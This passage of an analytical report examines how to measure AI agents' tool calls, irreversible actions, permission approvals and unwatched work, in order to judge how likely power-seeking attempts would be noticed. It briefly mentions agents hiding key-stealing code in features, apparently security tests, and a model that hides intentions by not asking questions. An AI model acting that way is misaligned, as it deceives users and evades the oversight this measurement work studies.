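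Small changes in a survey question's wording can change the answers a lot. In the survey for its June index, Anthropic asked about 9,700 Claude users what share of their work tasks AI *could* do entirely on its own. Their answers were systematically higher than the share of tasks in the same occupations that Anthropic observed people doing with Claude. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. These answers don't show whether respondents had ever let an agent work alone. The sample also excluded infrequent users, and about 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American employees.

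Developer surveys have the same weakness, because a developer who says she uses a coding agent every week might send it one request a week or hundreds.

Two invented firms, each with 5,000 employees, show how little "scaling agents" reveals. At the first, 40 developers use a coding agent and approve its commands. At Copilot's average of 242 tool calls per user per week, that is about 10,000 calls a week. The second uses an agent to handle 100,000 refund requests a week, and a human approves only refunds over $200. At five tool calls per request, that is 500,000 calls a week, many of them using company credentials and some of them moving money. Both firms could truthfully tell McKinsey that they are scaling agents, and each would count once toward the 40%.

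A survey could better measure what agents do, and with what permissions, by asking how many tool calls the firm's agents made last month, which company systems they could change, and what share of the agents' changes went ahead without approval. The senior managers who usually answer business surveys probably wouldn't know, so the questions would have to go to the staff who run the agents and can look up the answers in the logs.

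## Sorting actions by what they could change

A company that knows how many tool calls its agents made still has to work out what those calls could have changed. An analyst can sort the calls by the name of the tool, the full context of the call, or the kind of work the tool serves. Anthropic judged calls in context and labeled 0.8% of them irreversible. Stein classified tools using their descriptions and found that tools for taking action made up 65% of usage. The second figure is about 80 times the first, though someone could quote either as the share of agent activity with real consequences.

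### Tool names, context and kinds of work

Sorting actions by tool name needs the least data. Using only the names, analysts could tell that over half of Copilot's calls only read or searched. Analysts don't have to read customers' messages, and two analysts with the same list will get the same result. When the tools are public, analysts can also use this method early and without any company's help. Stein notes that an unofficial Google Calendar tool appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built one into its chat product and eight months before OpenAI did.

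Sorting actions by tool name works well for narrow tools, because a tool that sends cryptocurrency can do little else, but badly for a browser or, as in the Copilot logs, a terminal. In Stein's data, servers that give agents access to an unrestricted environment, such as the web or a whole computer, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026, and 94% of their downloads involved tools that act. Stein concedes that it is not possible to meaningfully classify what agents do with tools by tracking the tools.

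Judging an action by its context means reading the agent's instructions, the conversation so far and the details of the call. At this scale, only an AI model can do this. It can tell an email to a customer from an email to the developer's own test inbox, which isn't possible from a list of tool names. But the analyst needs access to private content and has to trust the model's judgement, which other people can't easily check. The context may also not show that a person checks the action later.

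Sorting by kind of work assigns each tool or call to an occupation. A financial or medical regulator can then find the tools or calls in its field, and economists can compare agent activity with employment. But, as with the economic indices, the label doesn't show what the agent did.

The bug fix from earlier, with its four tool calls, shows how far apart the methods can land:

| Method | Open the file | Edit a line | Run the tests | Commit | Result |
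|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name, in Stein's categories | Perception | Action | Action | Action | 75% action |
| Full context | Reversible | Reversible | Reversible | Reversible | 0% irreversible |
| Kind of work | Software | Software | Software | Software | 100% software work, probably medium stakes |

The test run counts as an action here because Stein instructed the classifying model to count all code execution as an action. Stein's definition alone does not make clear whether a test run is one.

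### Nearly a million calls through Anthropic's API

Anthropic drew 998,481 tool calls at random from traffic on its public API between late 2025 and early 2026. The analysis had three steps:

1. Claude read each call together with the agent's standing instructions and the conversation up to that point.
2. It answered a set of questions about the call, such as which field the work belonged to, whether the agent seemed to have safeguards and whether anyone could undo the action. For each question it could also answer that the context did not show.
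3. Anthropic grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the risk and autonomy scores in each.

Claude labeled 0.8% of the calls, about 8,000, as irreversible. It judged that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% involved a person in some way. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

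The large share of software work probably lowers the share of irreversible calls, because developers can reverse most edits. Anthropic doesn't break down the 0.8% by field, but if every irreversible call came from outside software, the share there would be 1.6%. At that rate, if non-software work grew from half of all calls to three quarters, the overall share would rise to 1.2% without any agent gaining new permissions. The sample predates the jump in customer-service spending that Ramp recorded between June and October 2026, so the mix may already have shifted toward non-software work.

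Anthropic's post defines "irreversible" only by an example, an email to a customer, and puts the precise definitions, the prompts and the validation in a PDF appendix. Anyone who reuses the 0.8% figure needs the precise definition, because many cases are debatable. An agent might delete a file that has a backup, publish a post and remove it an hour later, or ship a faulty update that engineers roll back after some customers have lost an afternoon's work. A strict definition would count the last two as irreversible, but a loose one would not.

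The post also doesn't give the share of unclear calls, which Claude did not classify. If they were 5% of the sample and a tenth of them were irreversible (both invented figures), they would add half a percentage point to the published share of irreversible calls, increasing it by more than half.

Anthropic could not separate production work from evaluations, and it suspects that many of the most alarming calls were security tests. If tests made up a tenth of all calls but half of the irreversible ones, the irreversible share in real use would be 0.4 / 90, or 0.44%, instead of 0.8%. Tests could also make the measured share too low, because most test agents never touch anything that matters and their harmless calls add to the total.

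All of this describes one company's customers in one winter. Agents built on other companies' models may have different tools and different users.

### Risk and autonomy scores

Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means that a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 means that it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means that the agent seemed to be following explicit human instructions, and a high one that it was working independently. These are some of the clusters at the extremes:

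| What the agents were doing | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals API keys inside ordinary-looking features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving containers of sodium metal and reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Fetching patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
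| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Checking the health of computer systems | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Risk and irreversibility are different. Nobody can unsend a meeting reminder, but reminders have a lower risk score (1.7) than updates to web applications (3.6), which engineers can usually roll back. Fetching medical records changes nothing and scores higher than either, so an analyst who drops every read-only call as harmless would exclude some of the riskier actions.

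Some scores are puzzling. Cryptocurrency trades are rated half as risky as looking up a patient, even though the trades are irreversible and independent of human direction. Claude may have taken many of them for simulations or very small trades, but the averages don't show why the score is low.

Most clusters have low risk scores, while autonomy varies widely. Very few clusters in the chart combine high risk with high autonomy. Of the clusters in the table, only the key-stealing code scores 6 or more on both, and it is the kind of work a security tester would give an agent. Excluding tests would therefore leave even fewer clusters that score high on both.

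That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because of how Anthropic built the chart. Each point is a cluster average, and an average can hide a dangerous minority. If 90 calls score 3 and 10 calls score 9, the cluster averages 3.6, the same as deploying fixes to live applications. Anthropic also left out clusters with too few distinct calls or customers, to protect privacy. If a single electricity company had an agent that switched substations on and off, that work would not appear. Unusual, high-stakes uses are the likeliest to have only one or two customers, so the rule tends to remove what a reader looks for in that corner. (It presumably doesn't affect the 0.8%, which is a share of all calls.)

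The scores are also relative. Claude had no fixed criteria for each level and used general judgement, which let it account for things Anthropic had not foreseen. Anthropic considers the scores useful for comparing actions but less meaningful on their own. It is fair to say that fetching records scored higher than deploying code, but not that agents are at 2 out of 10 for risk, or that multiplying a score by a number of calls gives a total amount of risk.

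### Why 0.8% is a fragile number

Even with a settled definition and no tests in the sample, Claude will have mislabeled some calls. When a category is this rare, a tiny error rate can account for most of the calls counted in it.

Two numbers describe the errors. Sensitivity is the share of truly irreversible calls that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of reversible calls that it correctly leaves unflagged. The flagged calls are a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

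observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for AI models that label data.

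Anthropic's post doesn't give the sensitivity or specificity of the irreversible label, so an outsider has to try plausible values. With a specificity of 99.5% and a sensitivity of 80%, the true share is (0.008 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.003 / 0.795, or 0.38%. In that case, the sample would have held about 3,800 irreversible calls. Claude would have flagged about 3,000 of them, missed about 750 and wrongly flagged about 5,000 reversible calls, so more than 60% of the calls it flagged would have been reversible.

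If Claude never raised a false alarm but caught only 60% of the irreversible calls, the true share would be 0.008 / 0.60 = 1.33%, or about 13,300 calls. Both classifiers would have reported 0.8%, even though the true shares differ by a factor of 3.5.

| Specificity | True share if sensitivity is 80% | If 60% | If 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00% | 1.33% | 4.00% |
| 99.8% | 0.75% | 1.00% | 3.03% |
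| 99.5% | 0.38% | 0.50% | 1.54% |
| 99.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a specificity of 99.2%, false alarms alone would produce the whole 0.8%. At any lower specificity, the formula gives a negative share, a known flaw that *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) describes for medical tests. A negative share is impossible, so the assumed specificity must be wrong for these data. Claude's specificity must therefore have been at least about 99.2%, provided that most calls are reversible. The 0.8% sets no such minimum for sensitivity, which is why the values in the right-hand column can be so high.

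A specificity above 99% is hard to achieve. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments by reviewers of scientific papers were similar. It correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones, a specificity of 96.8%. A classifier with that specificity would flag about 32,000 of Anthropic's calls as irreversible even if every one were reversible. Claude evidently did better, probably because much of the sample was file reads and small edits that are hard to mistake for anything permanent.

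The same error rates do little harm when the category is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security holes in skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. Its classifier flagged 26.1% of the skills. Checks on 200 skills showed a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2%. Correcting for these error rates gives a share of 26.5%, because the missed skills and the false alarms nearly cancelled out. The same correction would turn Anthropic's 0.8% into an impossible minus 6.5%.

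AI judges do sometimes perform as badly as the 20% column assumes. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that checked agents handling transactions in production, and put its sensitivity at about 0.2. The judge flagged nothing in one part of the data, and the paper concludes that such a result cannot set a limit on the true rate without independent human checks. That judge had a different task, and spotting a sent email should be easier. The paper also warns that its corrections are only rough illustrations, because it measured sensitivity for patterns of behaviour and not for single turns. Still, a low rate from an untested classifier may mean only that the classifier misses most cases.

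Low sensitivity also makes the correction unstable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the margin of error can widen sharply when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a small number. At 20% sensitivity, raising the assumed specificity from 99.5% to 99.6% increases the corrected estimate by half a percentage point, from 1.54% to 2.04%. At 80% sensitivity, the same change increases it by an eighth of a point.

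Sampling error is small compared with the uncertainty described above. With 998,481 random calls, the 95% margin around 0.8% is about 0.02 percentage points either way, which is less than the rounding error in "0.8%". Calls by the same customer resemble one another, so the sample contains less information than its size suggests. If it were equivalent to only 10,000 independent calls, the margin would be 0.17 points, giving a range of 0.63% to 0.97%. That is still much narrower than the range of 0.38% to 1.33% from the two classifiers above. Sampling ten million more calls would not narrow that wider range, because the classifier would make the same kinds of errors on them.

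### Checking a rare label by hand

An analyst with access to the calls can measure the error rates instead of guessing them, by having people label a sample and comparing their labels with the classifier's. A random sample of 1,000 calls would contain only about eight irreversible ones, too few to measure sensitivity. Measuring specificity takes even more labels. If people check 94 reversible calls and find no false alarms, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3% (3 / 94). Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 reversible calls with no false alarms.

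Sampling the flagged and unflagged calls separately makes better use of the effort. A worked example with invented results, for a million calls of which the classifier flagged 8,000:

1. People check 400 of the flagged calls and find that 240, or 60%, really are irreversible. The flagged group therefore contributes 0.8% × 60% = 0.48%.
2. They check 3,000 of the unflagged calls and find six irreversible ones, or 0.2%. The unflagged group contributes 99.2% × 0.2% = 0.20%.
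3. The true share is about 0.68%.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the six missed calls. Finding six in 3,000 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.07% to 0.44%, so the total is roughly between 0.55% and 0.92%. The analyst should spend any extra time reviewing unflagged calls.

Filtering calls by tool name before they reach the classifier can reduce false alarms. If half the calls come from tools that can only read local files or search the project, the analyst can mark those calls reversible and send only the other half to the classifier. At 99.5% specificity, that cuts false alarms from about 5,000 to 2,500. Web requests should still go to the classifier, even when they look like reads, because an agent can leak a password by including it in a URL it requests.

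Anthropic's privacy rules prevented it from inspecting the underlying data by hand, so it validated the labels against internal data where it could. The correction works only if the error rates are the same in both datasets. If the internal data come mostly from Anthropic staff writing code, they will contain few refunds or customer emails, and a good score on that data is weak evidence that Claude labels those actions accurately elsewhere. Claude also labeled its own actions. An agent that mistook a real environment for a test may have acted on that mistake, and Claude could repeat it when labeling the same context. Labels from a different company's model would be a useful check, though two models can make the same mistakes.

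### The study of 177,436 tools

Stein, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, studied MCP servers, each of which offers agents one or more tools. Stein had no access to agents' tool calls. Searches of GitHub and of Smithery, a directory of such servers, produced 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to filter out documentation and unrelated code, which left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

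Sonnet then read each tool's name, description and accepted inputs, and classified the tool as perception, reasoning or action. Action is a broad category that covers logging in, running code, editing files, clicking on web pages, making phone calls, controlling robots and passing work to other agents.

Stein estimated usage from monthly downloads on NPM and PyPI, a similar library of Python software. Only 3,854 of the servers had download figures. Total downloads rose from about 80,000 a month in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65%, largely because of tools that control a browser or a whole computer. Among servers published by registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%.

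The starting share is less certain than the final one. Stein's own summary on the institute's website gives 24% instead of 27%. There were so few downloads in the early months that a single popular server could move the share by several percentage points.

Tools that take actions made up 36% of published tools but 65% of downloads, while perception tools, which look things up, made up 51% of published tools and 32% of downloads.

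### From downloads to calls

Downloads count installations, not calls. A developer who sets up a new virtual machine for each job may download the same server every day, while one who installed it a year ago and uses it every hour adds no new downloads. Tools built into products such as Claude or ChatGPT seldom appear in download counts, and neither do servers that run remotely.

Stein also had to divide each server's downloads among its tools, and counted one install as one use of every tool on the server. This gives more weight to servers with many tools. For example, suppose two servers each have 1,000 installs. One controls a browser with 20 tools, 15 of which take actions, and the other has a single search tool. Stein's method would count 21,000 uses, of which 15,000, or 71%, are actions. But if agents actually searched 50,000 times and used the browser tools 10,000 times, half of them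 to take actions, only 5,000 of the 60,000 calls, or 8%, were actions. The same installs could also have led to far more browser use than searching, so the method may overstate or understate the share of actions.

On NPM, the top 1% of servers, only 13 of them, received 79% of all downloads. Misclassifying one of these could noticeably change the overall share, as Stein acknowledges.

The sorting was fairly reliable. People with graduate degrees in machine learning labeled samples without seeing the model's answers, and agreed with it on 81% of tools. That accuracy is far too low to measure a category with a 0.8% share, but adequate for one with a 65% share. If the human labels are correct and sensitivity and specificity are both 81%, correcting for misclassification changes 65% to 74% and 27% to 13%. These corrections are crude, since the two error rates may differ and the popular servers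 may be easier or harder to sort than the rest. But random mislabeling tends to pull shares towards the middle, so it more likely hid part of the rise than created it.

### Stakes borrowed from occupations

Stein estimates how serious the actions might be using O*NET, the American occupational database. O*NET surveys workers on how much their decisions usually affect other people or their employer's reputation and finances, and converts the answers into a score from 0 to 100 for each occupation. Stein gives each tool the score of the occupation whose tasks it supports, and calls scores below 50 low stakes, 50 to 75 medium and above 75 high.

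Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Finance had more action tools for its high-stakes occupations than the general pattern predicted, including a fast-growing group that makes payments. Stein also found high-stakes tools for managing medication, filing taxes and steering drones, though relatively few came from established companies.

The scale uses public scores and needs no access to private data. However, it measures the consequences of a person's decisions across a whole job, and a tool usually does only a small part of one. Stein found that medical tools tended to process images and did not authorise prescriptions, so "high stakes" overstates what many of them can do. The scale can also understate the stakes. It rates a tool that grades students in bulk as low stakes, though a student who is wrongly failed might consider them high.

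The matching adds more error. Sonnet chose among 12 broad fields, then among the roughly 33 groups of tasks within that field, then among about 47 single tasks within that group. People agreed with its choice of broad field for 74% of the tools. Stein calls the lower levels less reliable and reports that GPT-5 and Sonnet agreed on them less than 70% of the time. The lowest level determines a tool's occupation, and therefore its stakes score. Stein also says that the absolute scores mean little, so the cut-offs at 50 and 75 are hard to defend as more than a way to make three groups.

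In a count of actions, the occupational score is best used only to break down the total by sector. It doesn't measure a particular agent's permissions. A system-administration tool gets the same score on a hobbyist's website as in a hospital.

### How 0.8% and 65% can both be right

Anthropic's headline figure is a share of the calls that agents made, while Stein's is a share of installations, spread over the tools that came with them. Anthropic also sampled whatever tools its API customers had connected, including private ones, while Stein could see only public tools.

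Most of the gap comes from what each category includes. Stein's includes every file edit and test run, nearly all of which a developer can reverse or ignore. Anthropic's includes only irreversible actions, and almost all of these also fall into Stein's category, since an agent that only reads seldom does anything permanent.

Nobody has measured what share of Anthropic's calls were actions in Stein's sense. If 65% were, every 1,000 calls would include 650 actions. At the published rate of 0.8%, 8 of those calls would be irreversible, or about one action in 80. The corrected rates of 0.38% and 1.33% would give one in 170 and one in 50. If only 40% of the calls were actions, which is closer to Copilot's mix of edits, commands and builds, the published rate would give one in 50.

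The restraint argument depends on the access an agent has during each call, so neither share suits it. Both shares leave out copying a password from a settings file, because it is reversible and would count as perception in Stein's scheme. The action share also includes millions of edits to files that offer no such opportunity.

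## Measuring how much runs without anyone watching

A record with no known attempts by AI agents to gain power is weaker evidence of good behavior if attempts could have gone unnoticed. Someone is more likely to notice an attempt when a person follows the work than when the agent runs alone, so the share of actions that ran unsupervised matters as much as the total number of actions. Most of the figures people quote for that share measure something else, such as how long agents work or how often users click "approve".

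### Four questions behind "autonomous"

"Autonomous" can mean that an agent takes many steps between messages, that nobody approves each step, that nobody is watching, or that nobody checks the work afterwards. A job can be autonomous in some of these ways and not others. If the developer in the bug-fix example turns on auto-approve, follows the agent's output on the screen, and ships the commit without reading it, someone is watching the agent, but nobody approves each step or checks the result. Another developer might click "approve" four times while talking to a colleague, then read the finished change line by line.

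| Question | Evidence that bears on it | What that evidence misses |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent take many steps on its own? | Tool calls per turn, length of turns | Whether anybody was there |
| Did a person approve each step? | Permission settings, standing rules, records of prompts | Whether the person read the prompt |
| Did anybody watch? | Interruptions and corrections during the work | People who watched and saw no reason to step in |
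| Did anybody check afterwards? | Reviews of pull requests, audits of logs | Effects that never show up in the code |

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role the user can take: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The user might not actually take that role, so an agent at the observer level may run with nobody watching it.

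### How long agents work between messages

Anthropic timed turns in interactive Claude Code sessions, from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests it may have fallen because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, because people returning from the holidays swapped hobby projects for narrower tasks at work, or both.

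The often-repeated 45-minute figure describes one turn in a thousand. But if turn lengths in GitHub Copilot were distributed the same way, about 95,000 of its 95.1 million turns in the June week would have lasted that long.

Long turns also contain more than their share of the actions. Suppose 95 of 100 turns have four tool calls each and the other five have 150 each. If people watch every short turn and none of the long ones, only 5% of turns are unwatched, but those turns contain 750 of the 1,130 tool calls, or 66%. The unwatched share of turns therefore can't be applied directly to a count of tool calls.

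Turn length is also a loose measure of how much an agent does, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner and an agent that splits a job among several helpers does more in less time. Definitions of a turn vary too. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses records that Claude Code sends to the companies using it, defines a turn as everything between two human inputs. If clicking "approve" counts as an input, a turn that Anthropic would time at 20 minutes could become a dozen short ones.

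### How many steps nobody approves

In data Anthropic published in February 2026, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the rate was over 40%. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the rise may come from people eventually changing a setting they never liked.

The sample covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the post had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users make a large part of all tool calls, so 40% is a better starting point than 20% for splitting up a count of actions.

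Even 40% probably understates how often steps ran without individual approval, because a user can leave prompts switched on and still write standing rules that let most commands through. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for terminal commands by June. It says 5% allow any command and another 43% allow programs such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can run any command. It is unclear whether those are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, 48% had in effect switched off approval for the terminal; otherwise, about 24% had. Separately, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts altogether.

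Claude Code has changed since these figures were measured. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have run in "auto mode" unless the user has chosen another default. Large companies and API customers still had to opt in when the change took effect. In auto mode, an automated classifier checks each tool call and blocks those it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If it blocks three calls in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

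Anyone counting unsupervised actions now has to decide how to treat calls that only a machine approved. These calls are unsupervised if nobody was watching. But a classifier may catch or record an attempt that a person would have missed, so it can raise the chance that somebody notices. The simplest solution is to record whether a person, a standing rule, a classifier or nothing approved each call.

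### What an approval is worth

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This alone doesn't prove they are careless, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if that share of the requested actions were harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, which suggests they do push back when they see something worth judging.

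Measuring whether people pay attention to permission prompts requires some prompts that a careful person should reject. Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for what they thought was a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the test was about permissions. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

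Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Putting the two results together gives all four outcomes:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers rejected only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so adding a human prompt behind the classifier would have caught very little in this test. Testers also rejected a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

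Anthropic was arguing for a product change, and the testers were working in someone else's test environment, where they would have lost nothing if a computer had been ruined. People are probably more careful with their own machines. Participants did rather better, though not well, in another experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), which included seven actions in which an agent overreached. Those who approved each action themselves let through 40% of the overreaching actions they saw, and those with an automated reviewer let through 46%.

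A third group wrote rules in advance and approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were prompted about. That figure isn't comparable with the others because these participants saw only the actions that their own rules sent to them for approval.

For the restraint argument, these rates roughly estimate the chance that an approver stops an attempt. Assuming a person would have caught every attempt in an approved session makes the limit on attempts more than seven times too tight if the real rate is 13.6%, and twenty times too tight if it is 5%. Somebody may still notice an attempt later, so the chance of discovery is higher than the chance of rejection.

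### What developers say they do

Surveys suggest that developers themselves see approval and attention as different things. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers:

| How they handle permission requests | Share |
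|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Look mainly at the file named | 31.8% |
| Look mainly at the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. That is some reassurance, though an agent that sends data out through an ordinary-looking web request might not get that extra scrutiny.

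These are self-reports from volunteers. Many were recruited through professional contacts and online forums, and more than half worked in Sweden or Brazil. People who study security warnings would expect roughly this gap between the 47.7% who say they read requests carefully and the 13.6% of testers who caught a dangerous one. But the groups and tasks were different, so the gap doesn't measure how far people overrate themselves.

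In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approve seven kinds of agent action without close review. The share answering "often" or "very often" ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. That figure is a share of developers, not of actions, and it would have been higher if the survey had listed more kinds of action.

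Wu and colleagues also found that 61% of developers who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes still often approved some kind of action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. People who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents were more likely than others to approve actions without close review (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers on safety-critical systems reported less close review for six of the seven kinds of action and closer review for none, so people may watch agents less closely where more is at stake.

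### Who is watching

An interruption is the clearest sign in a log that somebody was present. In Claude Code, users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. If interruptions were independent, a ten-turn session would have a 40% chance of containing at least one at the lower rate and a 61% chance at the higher rate. A lack of interruptions is only weak evidence that nobody was watching, since an attentive user has no reason to stop an agent that is doing well.

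Some interruptions are also weak evidence that someone was watching. Anthropic sampled 500,000 interruptions and found that 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A developer can come back from lunch, find the agent stuck and interrupt it without having watched it work.

Anthropic interprets the simultaneous rise in auto-approvals and interruptions as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That may be right, but the published rates are averages for users with the same experience, which combine auto-approved sessions with others. Suppose that experienced users interrupt 2% of turns in auto-approved sessions and 13.7% in the others. If auto-approved sessions contain 40% of the turns, the average is still 9%, even though hardly anyone is watching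 those sessions. Anyone with the logs could settle this by calculating the interruption rate for auto-approved sessions alone.

Claude also stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A question brings a person back into the work, but only if the model decides to ask. A model that was hiding something would be least likely to ask when it mattered, so these pauses shouldn't count as oversight in an argument about power-seeking.

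In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, and 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. These shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 9% of respondents chose both, which is reasonable because people watch some jobs and leave others alone. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they watch the output and intervene when needed. Neither survey included a question about what share of an agent's actions people watch.

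Wu and colleagues also compared how much autonomy developers grant for eleven kinds of work, from planning to testing. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. Breaking down an estimate of the unwatched share by task therefore adds little. A random sample of users, weighted by how many tool calls each one makes, would be far more useful.

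### Human involvement in API traffic

Claude Code is one product. The sample of API calls that Anthropic had Claude label covers many customers' agents:

| Measure | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| Agent appears to have at least one safeguard | 80% |
| A person appears to be involved in some way | 73% |
| The same, on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code | 87% |
| The same, on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler | 67% |

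The 80% includes agents that run with restricted permissions and nobody present, so it measures protection in general rather than supervision. The 73% comes closer to measuring supervision, but Anthropic says to treat it as an upper limit. Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, but was nearly always right when it reported none. Many transcripts contain text from a person who isn't steering the agent, such as a customer whose message it is sorting. If one in ten of the "human" labels were wrong, the true share would be about 66%.

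The remaining 27% isn't a firm figure for calls with no human involved either, since it may include calls that Claude left unclassified and calls whose results a customer's staff check afterwards.

"Involved in some way" is also a much weaker condition than watching. All four tool calls in the bug fix would probably count as involving a person because the conversation opens with a developer's request, even if the developer then walked away.

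The drop from 87% to 67% means that the share without visible involvement rises from 13% to 33%, about two and a half times as much. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as steps multiply, and that experienced users, who give agents more freedom, probably bring the harder tasks. Complex tasks also give an agent the most room to do something its user didn't intend.

### Scheduled and background agents

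Some agents run without a person starting or watching them. Gülen (2026) describes Automations, a tool that the coding company Cursor launched in March 2026. It starts an agent when someone adds code, a Slack message arrives, or a timer runs out, and brings people in only when needed. According to Anthropic's August post, research agents at the self-driving company Nuro work overnight to improve test scores and leave finished pull requests for review in the morning.

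The best data leave out runs like these, which are the least likely to have anyone watching. Anthropic's turn lengths, auto-approve rates and interruption rates for Claude Code all come from interactive sessions, as does its later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The number of tool calls in the excluded sessions is unknown.

The number of agents a person runs at once gives some indirect evidence of how much work goes unwatched. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents simultaneously at some point each week. Cursor reports that 86.6% of its most engaged group of users had started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the top tenth. A person can closely follow only one stream of work at a time, so when three agents are running, at least two are working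 unobserved, even if the user never leaves the screen.

These are the shares of people who ran overlapping agents at least once, so they don't show how much of the time agents overlapped. The top tenth of Cursor's users consume nearly two-thirds of its tokens, so their behavior affects any total far more than the typical user's does.

Cursor's cloud agents run on the company's servers while the user does something else, but users often come back to them, so background work isn't always unattended. About a third of conversations that end after one turn produce a pull request, compared with more than four in five of those with twelve or more turns. Someone who sends an agent a dozen messages is directing the work, though probably not watching every command.

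### Ramp's weekend test

*No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 2026), a Ramp note written with Ryan Stevens, argues that if agents working around the clock made up a growing share of AI use, business use would spread more evenly across the week and weekend use would rise. Neither happened. Sunday's share of business token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's 6.5% share of card transactions. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

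The test becomes more precise as a mixture of two kinds of use. Let *a* be the autonomous share of all tokens, *A* the part of autonomous use that falls on a Sunday, and *H* the part of human-directed use that does. The observed Sunday share *S* is then

*S* = *a* × *A* + (1 − *a*) × *H*

and solving for *a* gives

*a* = (*S* − *H*) / (*A* − *H*)

If agents worked around the clock, a seventh of their use, or 14.3%, would fall on Sundays. If human-directed use follows card spending, its Sunday share, *H*, is 6.5%. At the end of 2025, 9.8% of all use fell on Sundays, so the formula gives an around-the-clock share of (9.8 − 6.5) / (14.3 − 6.5), or 42%. For the summer of 2026 it gives −3%, which in practice means none.

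Taken literally, 42% of business AI use was autonomous at the end of 2025 and all of it had stopped nine months later, while agents were spreading rapidly. That is hard to believe, and the result depends heavily on both assumptions:

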